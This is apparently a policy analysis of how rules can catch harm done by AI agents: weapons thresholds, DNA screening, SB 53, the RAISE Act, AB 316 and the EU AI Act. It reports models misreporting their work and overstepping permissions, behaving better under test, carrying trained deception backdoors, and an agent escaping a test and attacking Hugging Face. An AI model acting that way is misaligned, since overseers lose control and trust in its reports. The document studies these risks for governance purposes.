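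Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

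Unlike a computing threshold, these tests measure something close to the danger itself. However, they require more judgement, and the company that makes the judgement also sells the model. Many developers don't test at all. More than 100 researchers have endorsed safety testing of open biological models before release, but Righetti and colleagues cite a finding that developers did this in fewer than 2.5% of releases.

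Weapons thresholds also tend to measure how much a model would help someone who wants a weapon (case 1). A model far below the threshold might still order the wrong virus for an honest laboratory.

### Measuring what a system tends to do

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

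*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives the reasons for the decision, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at "scope authorization", meaning that it would push ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

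Both problems can occur without a malicious user. An AI agent that uses an unsafe tool to finish a lawful task falls under case 2, and one that does so against instructions falls under case 4. GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so greater capability came with worse behaviour. A check on its waiting customers would have found nothing wrong with them.

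The decision shows that a developer can use propensity as a trigger for a costly control. But OpenAI itself ran the tests, set the threshold and made the decision, and a company under more commercial pressure could set a lower threshold. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a weak test on its own. If an old model oversteps in 3% of 1,000 jobs, it oversteps 30 times. If customers give its replacement 10,000 jobs and it oversteps in only 2% of them, it oversteps 200 times. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that November.

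Developers can define loss-of-control thresholds by a model's ability, even though this part of their frameworks seems the natural place for propensity. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set its threshold at whether a model could reason and hide its actions well enough to undermine human control if nobody took extra precautions. This approach is cautious because it doesn't rely on the model behaving well, but it treats equally able models alike, whether or not they are trustworthy. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments require developers to test for loss of control, publish their findings and answer to a public agency. Such outside scrutiny would make propensity tests more credible.

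Propensity tests can miss rare behaviour, since it takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4 apparently did in Anthropic's blackmail experiments. Retraining doesn't reliably fix a model that fails. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models to deceive when they saw a hidden trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to conceal it better. The result may not apply to tendencies that arise by accident, but it is a reason for testers to keep some tests that developers never use in training.

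### Classifying research on deceptive AI

Starace and colleagues want decisions about deception research not to depend on the researcher's intent. European law bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but exempts research done before a product reaches the market. Scientists may therefore build deceptive systems to study them, but they have no standard rules for doing so safely.

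Their model is the biosafety levels that laboratories use, which depend on what a pathogen can do and not on why someone wants to study it. They would score each project on five dimensions:

- how many of five ethical principles it could compromise if someone misused it
- how severe the harm could be
- whether anyone could undo the harm
- how many people it could affect
- whether it could fall mainly on people less able to protect themselves

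A project's worst score determines its level. One that scores 1 on four dimensions and 4 on the fifth goes to level 4, although its average is 1.6. This rule avoids the weakness in the laboratory grades that Bijl and colleagues proposed for the biological weapons treaty. Those grades averaged the scores, so good management could offset a grave technical risk.

Level 1 covers harmless cases, such as a tutorial that tricks people and immediately tells them so. It requires only ordinary research practice and documentation. Level 2 adds access controls and guidelines on publication. From level 3, researchers must work under institutional oversight to develop ways to detect and counter any deception they create. At level 4, they must also notify a regulator, pay for an outside security audit and accept limits on what they publish.

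This would help with an honest scientist whose dangerous work would pass an intent check. Intent still plays some part, because the first dimension assumes a misuser and level 4 includes mechanisms "designed or optimized to evade detection". Whether a mechanism fits that description depends partly on what its designer was trying to do.

A bigger difficulty is that somebody must first recognise a project as deception research. Starace and colleagues themselves stress that models can learn to deceive without anyone designing them to, and that rules limited to intentionally deceptive systems would not cover such models. OpenAI meant GPT-6.1 Astra to be a better assistant. A team with that aim would have no obvious reason to fill in a form about deception, and would discover the problem only by testing what the model tends to do.

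### Two checks on one DNA order

The White House's November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA combines an intent trigger with a capability trigger, because certified suppliers check both the customer and the sequence. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The software looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

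Suppose a federally funded veterinary laboratory uses an AI agent to buy supplies, and the agent orders DNA for a gene from a dangerous virus. In case 1, the laboratory's director wants a weapon, and the supplier's customer check might reveal that. In case 2, the agent orders the gene on its own initiative to speed up a vaccine project. The laboratory is genuine and its staff are honest, so the check finds nothing. In case 3, a stranger has planted the order in an email, and the check again finds nothing. In case 4, the laboratory has closed but its account still works, and a supplier that verified the account last year may not check it again.

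The sequence check gives the same result in all four cases, but what happens after a match is less certain. Under the 2024 framework that the new policy replaced, a match led the supplier to check whether the customer was legitimate, according to the Center for Health Security's *key policies*. If the supplier checks by emailing the address that placed the order, the AI agent may reply with a convincing explanation. It would be better to telephone a named scientist, who in case 2 could say that nobody at the laboratory had asked for the gene. As a further safeguard, the new policy requires verified screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

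The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. A machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This control suits AI agents well because the equipment itself blocks unauthorised jobs. The rule covers only new machines. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back these older machines but doesn't require them to.

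Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also quoted by 王, points to the lower limit of 50 nucleotides. A terrorist could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. An AI agent told to save money could do the same without intending to evade anything, if it found that short pieces were cheaper.

NIST has said that existing tools might not detect dangerous sequences designed by AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, sees a similar weakness in any rule that relies on lists of sequences or organisms. Synthetic cells range from mixtures that can't reproduce to structures with their own genomes, and many don't fit existing biological categories. Tucholski would judge them by their properties, intended use and setting. If an AI agent made the cell, its properties and setting would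 still be informative, but its intended use might not be.

The policy's most obvious gap is that it covers only people and organisations that take federal life-science funding. A pesticide company that pays for its own research can buy from any supplier. Many suppliers may screen every customer, but no rule requires it, and those that serve only private customers save money by not screening. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers and have NIST test the screening software against sequences designed by AI.

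Even broad coverage would leave room for a persistent buyer. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen, that 90% of those catch a given order, and that a buyer picks suppliers at random:

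0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The first supplier would refuse the order 72% of the time. But if the buyer tried up to three suppliers, each refusing independently at that rate, the chance that at least one would fill the order would be 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%.

Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers to keep bad actors unsure which supplier might let an order through. A terrorist may not risk a first attempt if they expect that a refusal would bring the police. An AI agent may treat a refusal like an out-of-stock notice and try the next supplier, so suppliers would need to tell each other about refusals quickly.

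### A worked example with invented figures

The sequence check places little burden on honest customers because they buy few dangerous sequences. Other capability triggers are less precise. The following example uses invented figures to compare intent, capability and propensity triggers when most users are honest but some systems overreach.

A commercial laboratory receives 10,100 jobs a year from AI agents. Malicious operators are behind 100 of them, all harmful. The other 10,000 come from honest operators, who use two kinds of model:

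- 2,000 jobs run on a model that overreaches and causes harm 5% of the time, which makes 100 harmful jobs.
- 8,000 jobs run on steadier models that cause harm 0.5% of the time, which makes 40.

In total, 240 jobs are harmful and 9,860 are harmless. More than half of the harm comes from honest operators.

With the intent trigger, the laboratory refuses customers who fail a background check. The check catches 70% of malicious operators and wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones. With the capability trigger, the laboratory refuses every job that uses a listed dangerous technique. 90% of the harmful jobs and 20% of the harmless ones use such a technique. With the propensity trigger, the developer withdraws the overreaching model and its users switch to a steadier one.

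| Trigger | Harmful jobs prevented (of 240) | Harmless jobs refused (of 9,860) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 71 | 99 |
| Capability | 216 | 1,972 |
| Propensity | 90 | 0 |

The background check stops 70 of the 100 malicious jobs but only about one of the 140 harmful jobs from honest operators, and it stops that one by chance. The capability trigger prevents the most harm, but it turns away nine harmless jobs for every harmful one. Honest scientists would complain, and some would take their work to a laboratory without that rule.

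Withdrawing the overreaching model cuts the number of its 2,000 honest jobs that cause harm from 100 to 10, and all of those jobs still get done because users can switch to another model. Malicious operators can switch too, so the withdrawal does nothing about them. It also depends on the developer noticing the problem. If the tests had an even chance of revealing it, the trigger would prevent 45 harmful jobs on average instead of 90. Users would also lose whatever the withdrawn model did better.

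A trigger can also lead to review instead of refusal. The laboratory could use the list of techniques to choose jobs for a person to review. That person would review 2,188 jobs, or about nine each working day. If the reviewer caught 80% of the harmful jobs and wrongly refused 2% of the harmless ones, the laboratory would prevent 173 harmful jobs and refuse only 39 harmless ones.

If the review only repeated the same background check, it would prevent about 64 harmful jobs, because it would find nothing wrong with the honest operators. To prevent 173, the reviewer has to look at what the AI agent plans to make and whether its operator wants it made.

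### Matching triggers to the four cases

| Test case | Intent | Capability | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A malicious operator orders the harm | Works unless the operator fakes a purpose | Works if the danger is on the list | Helps only if the AI agent tends to refuse harmful orders |
| 2. A lawful operator's AI agent chooses a harmful means | Finds nothing | Works if the means is on the list | Works if the tests reveal the tendency |
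| 3. An outsider redirects the AI agent | Finds nothing when applied to the operator | Works at the point of action | Works if the tests include planted instructions |
| 4. Nobody directs the AI agent | Finds nobody to check | Works at the point of action | Works for disobedience, but not for a forgotten AI agent |

For case 1, intent and capability work best together. A supplier can limit the burden on honest customers by asking more questions only about those who want something dangerous. A more obedient AI agent also obeys fraudsters, so developers have to test both its tendency to stay within instructions and its tendency to refuse harmful ones.

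In Case 2, a propensity trigger is most useful when the harm is done by ordinary means. No list of dangerous capabilities would include writing to customers, so a capability trigger would not cover an AI agent that invents a cancellation fee. When the means is a virus or 20 kg of poison, a check at the laboratory or the supplier is more dependable than a test of the model months earlier, because the check applies to the actual order. A regulator could use both checks and model tests, and let AI agents with a good record work under fewer checks. That would encourage developers to improve their models' behaviour, but also to train the models specifically to pass the test.

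In case 3, vetting can't screen the outsider, who never applies for an account. The developer can measure how often planted instructions succeed, and a batch limit can still stop some of those that get through.

In case 4, the right trigger depends on why nobody is in charge. If an AI agent ignores its instructions, tests can in principle reveal that tendency. The closed shop's agent follows its instructions, so it would pass those tests, and a list of dangerous goods won't stop it if it orders only biscuits. The trigger should be the lack of supervision. A company hosting the agent could check for this by requiring a person to renew the account every 90 days, say, and suspending it if nobody does.

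## Rules that name harm done without a human decision

In some recent laws, a lack of human supervision already triggers certain rules. The main example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most powerful AI models. It covers some of the harm a model might do without human direction, a kind of harm that export law and the weapons treaties handle badly.

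### California's SB 53

Most of the law's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

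- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evading the control of its developer or user

Helping someone with a weapon fits the older model, in which AI adds to what a person can do, but an AI could carry out a cyberattack unsupervised or escape control without any malicious person being involved.

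The wording might, oddly, exclude some of case 1, where a malicious operator orders the harm. In the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people approved perhaps four to six decisions in each attack. If that was meaningful oversight, the definition might not cover the risk of a similar campaign doing $2 billion of damage, though it would cover the same campaign with nobody watching. Criminal law already covers the hackers, but it doesn't make the developer assess the risk beforehand.

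A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the abandoned federal export framework. Large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework. It has to cover models used only internally, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months.

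All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if anyone is hurt. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even without an injury, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception rule is close to a propensity trigger because it depends on the model's behavior, not on anyone's intent.

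Serious incidents can still go unreported. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. If nobody was injured and the damage was below $1 billion, the duty to report the incident would have depended mainly on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI itself. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

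Critics think the law is too weak. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The law mostly requires developers to follow rules they wrote themselves, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that transparency produces evidence for later laws, though they want stronger independent checks on what companies disclose.

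### Borrowing a crime from humans

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind. In California, murder is an unlawful killing with malice aforethought, and theft by false pretence requires an intent to defraud. SB 53 applies these crimes to a model's conduct without explaining how to treat the state-of-mind requirement.

One option is to ignore the mental element of murder and consider only the outward act. Suppose a data error leads a hospital's AI agent to give 60 patients a fatal dose. The agent's conduct would then be murder, although a nurse who made the same honest mistake wouldn't be a murderer. The legislature listed murder but not manslaughter, which suggests it didn't mean to include every death.

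Another option is to look for something like intent in the model. Google DeepMind's broad definition of what a system "knows" might help, since researchers could search the model's internal activity for the reason behind a harmful act. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research showing that a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect what shaped its behaviour. A developer with 15 days to file a report would be very unlikely to determine whether the model had something like intent.

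The best way to read "if the conduct had been committed by a human" is to imagine a person who did the same things with the same information, and infer that person's intent from the conduct, as juries often do.

Suppose the retailer's AI agent invents a $40 cancellation fee and collects it. A person who did this knowing from the price list that there was no fee would be committing theft by false pretence. If the list still contained an old fee, the person would have made an honest mistake. The AI agent would also have to charge more than 25 million customers to pass $1 billion, and a court would have to treat all those conversations as a single incident.

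The thought experiment works less well for carelessness. Someone who opens a dam's gates without checking for people downstream may be guilty of manslaughter, but probably not murder. If an AI agent drowned 60 people that way, the crimes SB 53 lists might not cover it. In that case, the law would apply only if the agent had evaded control.

These puzzles matter less than they would in a criminal trial, because SB 53 doesn't punish the model. A developer assessing risks before release can ask whether its model might plausibly rob or kill people when unsupervised. State of mind becomes important after an incident, when the developer has to decide whether it must file a report.

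### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act's text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the crimes it takes from criminal law.

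An earlier version of the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer could have argued that an AI agent's strange choice of means was improbable. The final version covers any foreseeable and material risk, which can include unlikely events.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. But the final version of the law cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's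 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require outside audits of AI models. The audits partly answer the complaint that developers check their own work, but they will not be required until a year after the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

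### Barring the autonomy defence

In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not claim as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law applies to harm of any size.

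The person suing must still prove the rest of the case. In an ordinary negligence claim, a customer who paid the invented cancellation fee would have to show that:

1. the retailer owed the customer a duty of care
2. it didn't take ordinary care, for instance because it let the AI agent write to customers without any checks
3. this failure caused the customer to pay
4. the customer lost money

AB 316 bars the retailer from arguing that the AI agent acted alone, but it expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The retailer could therefore argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, since it had tested the agent on thousands of conversations without finding a lie. That argument could leave no one responsible, as in Matthias's responsibility gap, especially for a kind of harm that no test or earlier incident had suggested.

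Business groups feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee replied that defendants could still rebut the plaintiff's case, and the final law says so. The committee knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), a supporter wrote that the bill merely clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

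AB 316 may therefore change few verdicts, though it saves victims from contesting the argument. The RAISE Act, by contrast, preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. A developer might try to count its model's unexpected behaviour as such a factor, but in a California civil case it couldn't use that behaviour as a defence in itself.

### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

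The European Union's AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It defines "intended purpose" as the use a provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose which may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

An AI agent's own choice of means doesn't fit well under either "intended purpose" or "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the EU AI Act. If a retailer uses an AI agent to retain customers, as its provider intended, and the agent lies to them, the retailer hasn't misused it and the provider didn't specify lying as a purpose. The lie is better described as a risk of the intended use. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the foreseeable risks of intended use as well as those of misuse.

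The reference to other systems is useful when one AI system operates another. If the pesticide company's AI agent used a hospital's dosing software to work out how much of a compound would kill, that use would fall outside the software's purpose, and no human would have had to choose it. Hiding instructions, as in case 3, is also a foreseeable kind of human behaviour, so a provider should plan for it.

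As of December 2026, most of these duties don't yet apply. They cover only high-risk systems, such as safety components in certain products and systems for education or the courts. EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

Many AI agents can do many kinds of tasks, so their providers might try to avoid the high-risk rules by describing the agents vaguely. Under draft guidelines quoted by DLA Piper (2026), a system presented as broadly applicable would count as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough to exclude them.

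A retailer's customer-service AI agent would usually fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Customers would have to be told that they were dealing with an AI system, but that disclosure wouldn't stop the agent from lying. The Act also bans harmful manipulation. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, compliance may require safeguards in an AI agent's design where such manipulation is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A $40 fee might not count as significant harm. The Commission describes its views on AI agents as "only preliminary".

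Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that even the high-risk rules will work well for AI agents. The Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, with remedies such as backup systems, so that requirement largely excludes an agent that works perfectly but pursues its goal in an unintended way. Article 9 is broader but covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. The company that deploys the agent often decides which tools the agent may use, but it has much lighter duties, mainly to monitor the agent and keep logs.

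In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) are more confident that the Act's general definitions suit AI agents, and they recommend that providers start by listing every external action an agent can take. But they conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. On that reading, the Act would keep some unpredictable agents off the market without proof that they had caused harm.

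### Loss of control in the code of practice

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, but providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

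Providers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition does not require a crime, a malicious user or an injury. The part on chemical and biological harm refers to "attacks or accidents", whereas SB 53 refers only to help with a weapon.

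The code also requires more than SB 53 after an assessment. A provider that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict the model or not release it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The provider still largely decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable, although independent evaluators take part.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider this the Act's best response to badly behaved AI agents, because providers have to test models with tools and over long tasks. They think it works better for a single harmful action than for an AI agent that gradually adopts worse methods over weeks. It also covers very few companies. The drafters assumed about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

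### Human control over autonomous weapons

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons would instead require a human decision-maker. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of government experts has led the work since 2017.

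The group agrees that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for a two-tier treaty or other agreement that would ban autonomous weapons that armies can't use in line with the laws of war, and put limits and requirements on all others.

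In 2025 most governments also supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". It allows supervision to vary with the situation instead of setting a fixed rule, such as one person approving every shot. A missile defence system over an empty sea might need less supervision than a drone in a city. Austria and Pakistan argued that the laws of war already imply such control. The United States called it useful guidance but not an existing legal requirement, while India and Israel questioned whether it would apply during design as well as use.

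No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. In September 2025, 42 States declared they were ready to negotiate, but others considered existing law sufficient. The group had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of an instrument, but it works by consensus, so one government could block it. Bruun and colleagues note that supporters could instead turn to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions.

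SB 53 and the human-control proposals both address machines that act without supervision. SB 53 lets developers release such machines but requires them to plan for the danger, while the weapons proposals would require armies to put a person back in charge. Human control is easier to require for weapons, because an attack is meant to destroy something and armies already have commanders. Requiring a person to approve every action of an office AI agent would remove much of the reason for using one. The idea that control should depend on context could still apply to AI agents, for example by requiring approval for an unusually large chemical batch but not for an email.

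### Bills in Congress

The state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a crackdown on state AI regulation, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but an act of Congress can override it. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a draft House bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

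Another bill responds directly to the attack on Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The order would depend on what a system can do, so the department could act without finding a culprit.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, whatever their makers intended. The magazine Reason objects that the act would criminalise AI systems that people already use.

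### Who has the duty and when

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who has the duty | Trigger | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers, above all large ones | Training compute, revenue and foreseeable catastrophic risk | Parts of all four, at catastrophic scale |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| AB 316 | In force | Anyone sued who developed, modified or used the AI system | A civil claim for harm | All four, if there is someone to sue |
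| EU high-risk rules | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers | Intended purpose in a high-risk area | All four, where the risk is foreseeable |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | In force, with a voluntary code | A few model providers | The model's capabilities | All four, at systemic scale |
| Autonomous weapons proposals | No treaty in force | States | A weapon that attacks without human intervention | Mainly 2 and 4, for weapons only |

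The pesticide company's AI agent had a laboratory make 20 kg of poison for trials that needed 200 g. SB 53 would matter only if the model's developer could foresee a catastrophe of this kind, and it would put no duty on the company or the laboratory. AB 316 would help people only after they were poisoned. The EU's high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover a pesticide project even once they apply. The European code comes closest to addressing this case, because the model's developer would have to consider chemical accidents before release, but it wouldn't require the laboratory to stop the batch.
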